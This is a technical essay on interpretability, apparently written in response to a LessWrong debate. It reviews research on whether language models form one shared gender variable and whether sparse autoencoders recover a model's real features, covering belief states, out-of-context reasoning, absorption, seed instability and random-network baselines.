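Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so the benefit of representing a variable also depends on how often it helps. Suppose that representing a person's sex lowers the loss by the same amount on a gendered pronoun as on a sex-specific medical word such as "ovarian" or "prostate". If one token in 50 is such a pronoun and one in 50,000 is such a medical word, the pronouns account for 1,000 times as much of the reduction in average loss.

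| | Pronouns | Medical words |
|---|---|---|
| How often they occur | 1 in 50 tokens | 1 in 50,000 tokens |
| Saving at each occurrence | 0.445 nats | 0.445 nats |
| Average saving per token of text | 0.0089 nats | 0.0000089 nats |

Predicting medical words better reduces the loss a thousand times less than predicting pronouns better, and gradient descent pushes the model to learn them more weakly in roughly the same proportion. Discussions of egg and sperm size are presumably rarer still, so a small or briefly trained model would probably learn about pronouns long before it learned anything about anisogamy, the difference in size between eggs and sperm. The commenter who cited the pronoun result had looked at a very small model, and didn't expect it to have a gender feature that covered both.

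### One shared variable or two separate ones

One model could compute a single variable for "woman" from a name and use it to predict both pronouns and medical words. Another could compute two variables from the same name, one for each purpose. If both variables have the right values, the two models give every token the same probability, so they have the same loss and next-token prediction as such doesn't favor either.

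The models respond differently when a researcher intervenes on them. Removing the shared variable would impair predictions of both pronouns and medical words, while removing the pronoun variable from the other model would leave its predictions of medical words unchanged. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can match on everything observed and still differ under intervention. The LessWrong author's question, whether a model without its gender feature could still talk about anisogamy, is about this kind of difference. The training loss can't measure it directly.

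When a model has limited capacity, sharing one variable across many predictions helps it predict text. Suppose that 200 kinds of clue (names, titles, words such as "aunt") indicate a person's sex, and that 50 kinds of word depend on it. Linking each clue separately to each dependent word takes 10,000 links, while linking them all through one variable takes 250. The model could use the other 9,750 links to predict something else.

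A shared variable also helps when examples are scarce. At the frequencies above, a billion tokens of text contain 20 million of the pronouns but only 20,000 of the medical words. If a first name comes before one in 10,000 of each, the model would see it before 2,000 pronouns but only two medical words. A model with separate variables would have to learn which medical words go with the name from those two examples, while a model with a shared variable could also learn from the 2,000 pronouns.

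Finally, a pronoun is sometimes the only clue to a person's sex, as in "The patient said she was afraid that the ___ cancer had come back". A medical variable that depended only on names would leave "ovarian" and "prostate" equally likely, at a loss of 0.693 nats. The pronoun raises the probability that the patient is a woman to 0.95, and if the patient's sex determines which word follows, the loss falls to 0.199 nats. Next-token prediction therefore rewards connecting pronouns to medical words, although a model could do that with an extra rule for "she" and still keep two variables.

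A model that used a single variable for both pronoun gender and anatomy would predict some texts poorly. For example, a report about a trans woman may use "she" throughout and also mention her prostate. To predict such a report well, a model has to represent gender and anatomy separately, while still using each as evidence about the other. So if a model's pronoun latent had no effect on its writing about sex cells, that alone wouldn't show a gap in the model's understanding.

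### Belief states

The theory that Shai and colleagues test describes how an ideal predictor would join scattered evidence. They assume that a process with hidden states produces the text. The predictor never sees the states, but it can keep a *belief state*, which is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. If η is the current belief state and the token *x* appears, the new one is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

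Here *T⁽ˣ⁾* is a table giving, for every pair of states, the probability that the process moves from the first to the second while producing *x*, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the repeating example, the predictor starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position in the cycle. If the first digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1, with weight 1/3, or the random digit, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Rescaling gives a probability of 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does.

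Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such processes and looked for these probabilities in the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. One process had three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream at the last layer recovered the fractal closely. It also did so when the researchers fitted it on only 20 percent of the data, but it failed when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input. These results make it unlikely that the regression itself created the shape.

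A second process tests the principle's claim about the whole continuation. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal representations followed distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions only weakly (R² = 0.31). So a network trained only to predict the next token also represented distinctions that affect only later tokens.

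This is good evidence that next-token prediction can lead a network to represent the hidden causes of its data. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and at most three distinct tokens, and the networks were close to ideal predictors. Shai and colleagues expect the belief states for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold them only in compressed form. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, which shows that accurate prediction doesn't require linear structure.

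Another limit, which no larger experiment would remove, is that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same text. Shai and colleagues expect a network to find a minimal one, with only the states that prediction requires. If the real process has further distinctions that never show in the text, training can't recover them. If "how writers present this person" predicts the text as well as "what sex this person is", the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

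### Concepts recovered up to a linear map

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a result about concepts instead of the states of a process. They assume that a set of hidden concepts *c* produces both the context *x* and the next token *y*:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c)$$

Under their conditions, the vector *f(x)* that the model uses to compute its output scores is approximately

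$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\ln p(c=c_i\mid x)\big]_i + b$$

The bracket lists the log-probability of each possible combination of concept values, given the context. *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* a fixed vector. For a single concept with two values, the formula reduces to one direction multiplied by the concept's log-odds. In the pronoun example, the name moves the log-odds of "woman" from 0 to ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. A later "she" adds ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, if the name and the pronoun are independent once the sex is known. Different clues would all push the activation along one line, which the LessWrong author doubts.

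The theorem needs a good deal to get there:

- The model has enough data and capacity, and training goes well enough, for its probabilities to match the true ones.
- The context affects the next token only through the concepts, all of which take discrete values.
- The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
- The vocabulary contains enough tokens with sufficiently different output weights.
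- The tokens used in the proof each say little about the concepts, and swapping one for another after the same context hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts.

The last condition fits gender badly. With equal numbers of women and men, "she" raises the probability of "woman" to 0.95 and "he" lowers it to 0.05, which is about as far apart as two tokens can move it. The approximate version of the theorem would therefore have to exclude the tokens that carry the most information about the concept.

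Even if every condition holds, the result is weaker than "models recover the concepts" suggests. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations, and a vector of a few thousand numbers can't preserve a separate log-probability for each, so the map *A* generally can't be inverted. The theorem concerns the last vector before the output, but researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers, where two separate mechanisms could still operate. The theorem also assumes a list of concepts. If the text depends on pronoun gender and reproductive anatomy as two concepts, the theorem implies a trace of both. It applies equally to facts about people and conventions among writers.

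### The argument from scattered traces

The LessWrong author, by contrast, expects a network to receive only scattered traces of a real thing. Anisogamy, for instance, has consequences that show up in medical records, field guides to birds, texts on cattle breeding and fiction about courtship. A network could learn the patterns of each kind of text separately. Together, these patterns would let it produce true statements about eggs and sperm, but no part of the network would represent anisogamy itself.

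A commenter asked whether GPT-4 would have learned a gender concept that affects both pronouns and knowledge of anisogamy. The author quoted a sound explanation of anisogamy from GPT-4o and agreed that the model has information about the relationship, but said this information was unlikely to be in its weight space or activation space. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a model's answer depends only on its prompt, weights and activations, apart from the random choice of tokens. The claim makes sense only if it means that no simple direction or component holds the information.

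The author also blamed autoregressive modeling, the practice of predicting each item in a sequence from the earlier ones. It assumes, the author argued, that the past determines the future, when really "the greater determines the lesser". But the method doesn't need that assumption. Any probability distribution over texts, whatever caused them, can be written as a product of next-token probabilities:

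$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In a detective story, the murderer's identity explains the clues in chapter two, but the name appears only in the last chapter. Predicting that name from the clues means treating earlier text as evidence of a common cause. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained did this with their hidden states. A weaker version of the author's complaint may still be right, since the order of a network's training data could affect which causes it learns easily.

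One commenter on the forum expected a model to gain from one shared variable. The arithmetic above supports this, at least where capacity or examples are scarce, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds that variable. Another reply was that a concept spread over many neurons or layers may still be simple in a suitable basis, or way of describing the network. Shai and colleagues found a clear case in a process with 36 belief states, where no single layer represented the belief states well but a linear map from all the layers together did. This supports the reply, but it should also worry anyone who relies on SAEs, because an SAE trained on one of those layers would have had access to only part of the structure.

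### Hidden facts in scattered training data

The scattered-traces argument implies that it should be hard for a model to recover one cause from many separate effects. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested something close to this by fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a small dataset. They gave five well-known cities, including Paris and Tokyo, code names such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction from a coded city to a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. Each statement fits many places, and only the whole set of about 5,000 statements per city identifies one.

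The fine-tuned models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. On a multiple-choice question about local food, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 57 percent, even though the other options came from neighboring countries. The training data included no questions of either kind. To rule out lucky guessing, the researchers measured how often the models gave the same answers for the wrong code names, and the models did consistently better with the right ones. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of being trained on them, so the fine-tuned models probably worked out the city during training and not while answering.

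Other tasks gave similar but less reliable results. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions could often write down a function's definition, but had trouble with the more complicated ones. Another task used biased coins. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time takes at least 122 flips at a 90 percent confidence level. In 22 of 24 cases, the probabilities a GPT-3.5 model gave to the two biases were enough to identify which coin it had trained on, although the models' absolute accuracy was low. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

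So gradient descent can combine scattered evidence about one hidden fact into something the model can use to answer quite different questions. This counts against the strongest reading of the author's argument. But GPT-3.5 had learned a lot about Paris before the experiment. The fine-tuning only had to connect a new name to that knowledge, which is much easier than building the concept of Paris from scattered evidence. The datasets were also unusually clean, with thousands of statements about one hidden fact in nearly the same form.

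In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a model after training of this kind. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by keeping its weights fixed and training a small addition to one layer. The addition contributed nearly the same direction at almost every token, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then trained only a single vector, which they added to the activation at the code name, and this worked at least as well on the tasks with cities and functions. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the concept, which its other mechanisms use, and that fine-tuning steers the activation towards it.

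If that is right, one vector can be enough to bring in everything the model has learned about Tokyo. But training with different random seeds produced vectors for the same function that pointed in quite different directions. The learned vectors also had little in common with the obvious candidate, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its code name. Several directions can evidently have much the same effect, so finding one that works doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction.

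A model can also join evidence from different texts and still get the world wrong. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five language models that the same mechanism produces both correct generalizations from new facts and invented ones. The mechanism associates concepts that occur together, and the result is true only if those concepts are causally related. A model that carried a fact about women from one kind of text to another would carry a stereotype in the same way.

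### Separate copies of one concept

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*, in which a network has several disconnected versions of one concept and each version interferes with unrelated things. Their main evidence comes from two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its color, so running it on every pixel draws the image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train the second, which has the same design, to reproduce the Picbreeder skull.

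The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them in different ways. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make an eye wink. The trained network shows no symmetry until the output layer, and changing one of its weights distorts the skull and usually breaks the symmetry.

To test whether the trained network might look orderly in another basis, as the commenter on LessWrong suggested, Kumar and colleagues re-expressed the activations along their main directions of variation. They also moved the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of basis. The disorder remained in both tests, which makes the commenter's suggestion much less plausible for this network, though it doesn't rule out every possible basis.

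The skull is a poor model of language training in one respect, because the network had to fit only a single image, with every pixel in its training data and enough capacity to draw both halves separately. Drawing them separately gave the same loss as sharing one representation, so training didn't reward sharing. Kumar and colleagues recognize that training on many skulls might bring the halves together, but they leave this open. Their evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. As they point out, GPT-4 may have one procedure for adding or many that together cover more cases, and its behavior alone can't show which.

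In the experiment most relevant to this dispute, Howe and Wingate (2026, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*) copied a model's vocabulary up to eight times, so that a text could appear in any of several "languages" with identical statistics and no tokens in common. A model could in principle learn English once and use it for every copy. They trained models with between 1.1 million and about a billion weights, the smaller ones on about 131 billion tokens each, far more than is usual for their size.

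The models mostly failed to share representations across copies. With eight copies, a model with 42 million weights needed five times as many training steps to reach one of the loss levels Howe and Wingate compared. Final loss also rose with the number of copies at every model size, as one would expect if the copies had to split the model's limited capacity. When Howe and Wingate gave corresponding tokens in each copy the same starting vectors, the disadvantage of having more copies disappeared. So a shared solution existed and gradient descent could keep it, but training from an ordinary random start didn't find it.

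They then added parallel texts, each giving the same passage in two of the copies. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but with fewer than eight copies this hardly helped them with ordinary text. With eight copies it did help once translations made up enough of the data, which was half for a model with a billion weights.

This weakens the commenter's expectation that downstream inferences would settle on one upstream feature. The copies stayed separate even though capacity was limited, examples were split between them, and sharing would have lowered the loss. Even explicitly linking the copies usually didn't merge them, which suggests that a sentence connecting "she" with "ovary" could teach a model only that connection.

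A smaller experiment comes closer to the case of gender. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the same facts about them both as biographies and as questions with answers. A model trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8 percent of the facts when continuing a biography. A model trained on both formats recalled only 18.8 percent in that setting, although it answered nearly all the questions correctly. Being able to recall a fact in one format did little to help the model recall it in the other.

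These results come from small models, most trained with only one random seed. The copied vocabularies also remove every hint that two texts are related, whereas real novels and biology textbooks share the word "female". The Byzantine Empire latent, which fires in three languages, shows that some models connect different presentations of the same subject. Howe and Wingate don't claim that the problem persists in large models, but they cite research in which frontier models failed to recall facts in one language when Wikipedia states them only in another.

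If a model does become more likely to share a variable across settings as the number of settings grows, it is reasonable to expect one gender variable for names, pronouns, kinship and clothing, since these occur together in almost any story. That variable is less likely to also cover anisogamy, the difference in size between eggs and sperm, because texts about it mostly discuss species rather than named people. A model therefore has few chances to use gamete size to predict names or pronouns, or the reverse.

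## What the training of a sparse autoencoder selects

An SAE trained on a model's activations may not have a separate feature for each of the model's gender variables. Training favors directions that help reconstruct the activations with few active features, and these aren't always the directions that improve the model's predictions.

The SAE's preference follows from its loss. Suppose a direction is present on a fraction *p* of tokens, always with length *s*, and doesn't overlap with anything else in those activations. Without a latent for it, the squared error on each of those tokens is *s*². With one, the best activation value is *s* − λ/2, and the latent lowers the average loss by

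$$p\,\left(s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

If λ is 0.4, a latent for a direction of length 2 reduces the loss by 3.24 each time it fires, compared with 0.64 for a direction of length 1. Suppose the two directions are equally common, but the model uses only the shorter one, to choose pronouns. An SAE with room for one latent would still reach a lower loss by representing the longer direction. Apart from λ, the formula contains only a frequency and a length, so the choice can't depend on the model's later layers or on any fact about women or egg cells.

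### Networks that have learned nothing

Text can supply directions of this kind even when the transformer is untrained. In a transformer with random weights, each token has a fixed vector, so every occurrence of "Stark" starts out the same. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, explain why later layers might preserve this. If the input is a sum of a few directions, *Dz*, then multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, a sum of equally few directions with the same coefficients. The nonlinear parts of a network complicate this, but a latent could plausibly fire on "Stark" in a later layer of an untrained network.

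Bricken and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing their one-layer transformer with one that had random weights. Automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a written label predicts where a latent fires, distinguished the two well. This result was reassuring, but it came from one very small model.

Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. Only some of these versions kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh noise in place of the token vectors, so that "Stark" had a different vector each time it occurred.

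For each SAE, they scored the automatic labels of 100 latents by having a language model use each label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text. In the largest model, the score curves for trained and randomized weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored relatively low, which fits the 2023 result. So this test gets worse at detecting learning as models get larger.

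The control suggests that the good scores come from tokens having consistent vectors. Its latents were almost impossible to label, even though its weights were fully trained, because no token had a consistent vector. In the random networks each token did have a consistent vector, and the latents scored well even though the networks were untrained.

Their latents were mostly token-level. One latent in layer 20 of a fully randomized network fired on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. Its automatic label was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A latent in a network at the start of training fired on "trainers" whether the word meant people at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. These latents respond to a piece of text regardless of its meaning, and the first one shows that a label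 can make such a latent sound like a concept.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomized ones. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. This is good evidence that abstract latents, such as the Byzantine Empire one, depend on something the model learned, whether about the empire itself or only about text that discusses it.

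### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. They mainly used Google's small Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In one version, the latent directions were random and stayed fixed during training. Another had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts made each latent fire. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (a cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles).

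The table gives average results for one type of SAE with about 160 latents firing per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latent, where guessing would score 0.50. One test behind the editing score replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

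| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the random encoder, about 30 percent of latents still scored above 0.7.

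Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline does well on all of them. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons across two models and several layers, and they were significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

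The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent can still learn a lot under this constraint. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature, but it can be useful with a lower cosine.

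The probing result for fixed random directions is harder to dismiss. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so one of them will correlate fairly well with almost any concept. Finding a latent that activates on texts about women, after searching an SAE for gender, is therefore little evidence that the latent is special. However, the activations in this experiment came from a trained model, which may well place similar texts near each other. If so, even an arbitrary direction would group similar texts together, and the result would count more against the SAE's choice of directions than against the model having any structure.

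### Splitting, absorption and merging

An SAE can also divide a model's concepts in ways that the model doesn't. In a wider dictionary, a mathematics latent can *split* into algebra and geometry latents. A single "woman" latent might similarly split into latents for women in sports reports, women in medical notes and heroines in novels. Activations within each group share more than gender, so a latent specific to the group reconstructs them with less error.

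The number of gender latents depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, so counting them can't show whether a model shares one gender variable across different kinds of text. A small SAE may average three separate variables into one latent, and a wide SAE may split a single variable into three latents.

*Absorption* happens when a general latent stays silent because a more specific one has taken over its work. Suppose the activation at "queen" is the sum of a "woman" direction and a "royal" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles:

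$$(1,0)+(0,1)=(1,1)$$

Suppose the activation for "queen" is (1, 1). An SAE with a latent for each direction represents it with two values of 1, while an SAE with a "queen" latent pointing along (0.71, 0.71) uses a single value of 1.41. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but with λ = 0.4 the sparsity penalty is 0.80 for the first and 0.57 for the second. Training therefore favors the second SAE, in which the "woman" latent fires for women in general but not for queens.

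Ablating this "woman" latent would leave the pronouns for queens unchanged, because the "queen" latent also contains the "woman" direction. A researcher who saw this might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent queens as women. The same problem affects the LessWrong author's question about anisogamy. If removing a gender latent left a model's writing about egg cells intact, the model might have a separate variable for biological sex, or a latent for female animals might have absorbed the shared gender direction.

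The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a model has separate variables for "people call her she" and "has ovaries", but both are present in nearly every relevant text in the SAE's training data. By the same arithmetic, one merged latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. The SAE would then show a single gender latent covering pronouns and anatomy, which would seem to support the commenter even though the model represents the two separately.

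Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, recorded a clear case of absorption with words that begin with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on 88 to 100 percent of these words in each group they checked. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on all the "ah" words but only 24 percent of the "ab" words and 34 percent of the "ap" words. Separate latents fired instead on most of the "ab" and "ap" words, and each of their directions contained some of the general "a" direction.

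But a latent for the letter "a" in general returned at much larger sizes, and it was also present at middle sizes when the researchers let more latents fire at once. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from forcing an SAE to use too few latents per text. If they are right, the problem comes partly from the SAE's settings, though a researcher with a single SAE can't easily tell whether its settings are right.

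### Different seeds

If an SAE simply uncovered a model's parts, training it again from a different random start should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize total similarity, since latents have no fixed numbering. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

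SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M had 42 percent of their latents in common, compared with only 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

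These figures are for top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older kind, which penalizes total activation value. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported over 90 percent overlap with that kind and smaller dictionaries. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training, so some of the instability may come from SAEs that haven't finished learning.

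Some kinds of latent are also much less stable than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a larger study across seeds, models and types of SAE, found that stable latents carry most of what matters for rebuilding activations and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and most respond to rare surface forms of text. A latent for common gendered words should therefore be more stable than one for egg and sperm size, which might appear in one run and not in the next.

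The unstable latents captured some real structure. Using artificial data with known structure, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that several SAEs can find the same small subspace, such as a plane, but choose different directions within it. In such cases, the subspace is a property of the activations, while the individual latents depend partly on chance in the training run.

Stability alone wouldn't settle the dispute either. Two SAEs trained on a random network might well both find a latent for "Stark", because the token is equally consistent in both runs.

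### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. The days of the week lay roughly on a circle, while colors, ages, temperatures and years formed other curved shapes. A smooth shape like these, with fewer dimensions than the space around it, is called a *manifold*. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shape has some effect on the model's output.

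If a model represents the seven days of the week as points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, an SAE can reconstruct them with four latents pointing up, down, left and right, usually with two firing at once, or with seven latents, one for each day. The activation values add up to about 1.27 on average with four latents and always to 1 with seven. The sparsity penalty therefore favors separate day latents if the dictionary has room for them, although they don't show that the days form a cycle. The four directions are also arbitrary, because rotating them all by the same angle works about equally well.

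In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two. Their SAEs spread each shape over far more latents than its dimensions required, and these latents were partly redundant. The researchers suggest that this accounts for some of the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds, because many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. This spreading may also explain why steering with one latent often works badly, because pushing along a straight line soon takes the activation off the curve.

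In their results for years, most of the SAEs had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that fired every ten years, on years with the same last digit. Years in one decade share a good deal of history, but 1917, 1927 and 1937 have little in common except how people write them. So the same SAE had some latents for years that could plausibly track time and others that almost certainly track numerals.

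Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to fire together or to exclude each other, in order to recover whole shapes. They recovered shapes for temperature, color and political bias, and found one nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. If gender has a similar structure, perhaps combined with age, then "girl", "woman" and "grandmother" latents could each cover part of it, and ablating any one of them would reveal little about the whole.

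### When a dictionary recovers true parts

Recovering the true parts is possible under some conditions. Most proofs in the older theory require that the parts occur independently and that their directions overlap little, according to the summary in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026). Gender badly violates the first condition, because gendered names, titles and pronouns occur together.

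The SAE's design also affects the directions of its latents. Costa and Tolooshams show that if each latent uses the same direction to read and to rebuild an activation, with no adjustable offset or scale, training pushes the directions of latents that fire together towards right angles. A more flexible encoder lets these directions overlap. A right angle between a pronoun latent and an anatomy latent might therefore result from the SAE's design.

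Peng, Kleinberg and Garg make the best case that SAEs find real parts of a model's activations. They assume that the model builds every activation from a fixed dictionary of directions, which they call atoms, and uses at most *K* of them for any one text. They prove that, if the texts are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some text.

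They also prove a result for dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. If *p_i* is how often atom *i* occurs, then a well-trained dictionary of size *m* recovers it whenever

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the atoms are in order of frequency and *C* is a constant. In other words, an atom has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary. The proof requires that every atom sometimes occurs without each of the others, since otherwise merging would be possible. A separate proof covers hierarchies, such as "queen" under "woman", where the specific atom never occurs without the general one.

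The theory was tested on SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the median was 1 percent. The SAEs agreed much more than one would expect from descriptions of latents as unstable, which fits the finding that SAEs agree mainly on what is common.

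But the experiments used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. The results may differ in a model that predicts the next token, because its activations also have to support a prediction at every position. The theory also assumes that atoms exist, and the curved concepts cast some doubt on that. Even if atoms exist, one could just as well be a property of how people write as of what they write about.

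Results on artificial data, where the right answer is known, are less encouraging. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct size and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, a top-k SAE found 99.9 percent of them, but the three other types found very few, and the worst found only 3. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in real models, the top-k SAE found 43 percent of the directions and the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all among the most common. All four still explained about 71 percent of the variance.

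This test may be harder than the real task in one respect, because it has a fifth as many active directions as dimensions, while the SAEs on Gemma used about a fourteenth as many. Still, it shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents are the true parts. It also agrees with the theory about which parts go missing. If eggs and sperm come up far less often than pronouns, an SAE may well have no latent for anisogamy even when the model represents it clearly.

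### Describing activations or describing the network

A more general objection is that methods like these describe activations, not the network that produced them. An SAE trained on layer 10 receives only that layer's vectors, which depend on the text and the first ten layers. Replacing the weights of every later layer with random ones would change neither the vectors nor the SAE. The SAE alone therefore cannot show whether later layers use a latent.

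The choice of training text also affects which directions an SAE finds. In experiments by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, SAEs trained on the same model but with different texts had no match for at least 41 percent of their directions. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but an SAE trained on novels and one trained on biology papers would presumably find different directions in the same network.

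The best reply is that training shapes a model's activations. Gradient descent adjusted every layer to reduce the same prediction error, so directions in earlier layers that helped later layers predict text had an advantage, and the activations should reflect this. Heap and colleagues found support for this in deeper layers, where latents became less tied to single tokens in trained models but not in random ones. They also point out that a random network does compute something, if only by passing on the structure of its input, so an SAE with token-level latents might be describing that network correctly.

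The reply makes it likely that many latents reflect something the model uses, but it doesn't show that any particular one does. Directions left over from the input can persist without being useful, and absorption and merging can distort the useful ones. To find out whether a given latent matters, a researcher has to change it and see how the model's predictions change.

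## The argument that latents sparsely predict error

The pronoun result that a commenter cited on LessWrong came from an experiment of this kind. The commenter argued that a good explanation of a base model explains how it predicts the next token, and that SAEs supply part of that explanation because removing certain latents changes the probability of a few tokens. The commenter didn't claim this of every latent, so a handful of convincing latents would be enough to defend the argument. For the same reason, the argument doesn't support claims about untested latents.

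The commenter's own phrase was that SAEs find features that "sparsely predict error", which could mean any of these:

- A latent's value forecasts where the model's loss will be high.
- Ablating a latent raises the loss, but only on a small set of tokens.
- The SAE itself learns from prediction error.

The pronoun example supports only the claim about ablation, and may even count against the claim about forecasting. In the earlier name example, using the name lowered the expected loss on a pronoun from 0.693 to 0.248 nats. A gender latent that fires when a name makes the person's sex clear would therefore indicate low error, although ablating it would raise the error a good deal. During training, a standard SAE learns from reconstruction error and never receives the next token.

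### Forecasting an error and causing it

Some latents probably do forecast error. For example, a latent that fires at the start of a sentence would, because many words could come next. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes latents tied to regulating entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probabilities. These might well forecast high loss too, but they are *dense* latents, which fire very often, so they wouldn't forecast it sparsely.

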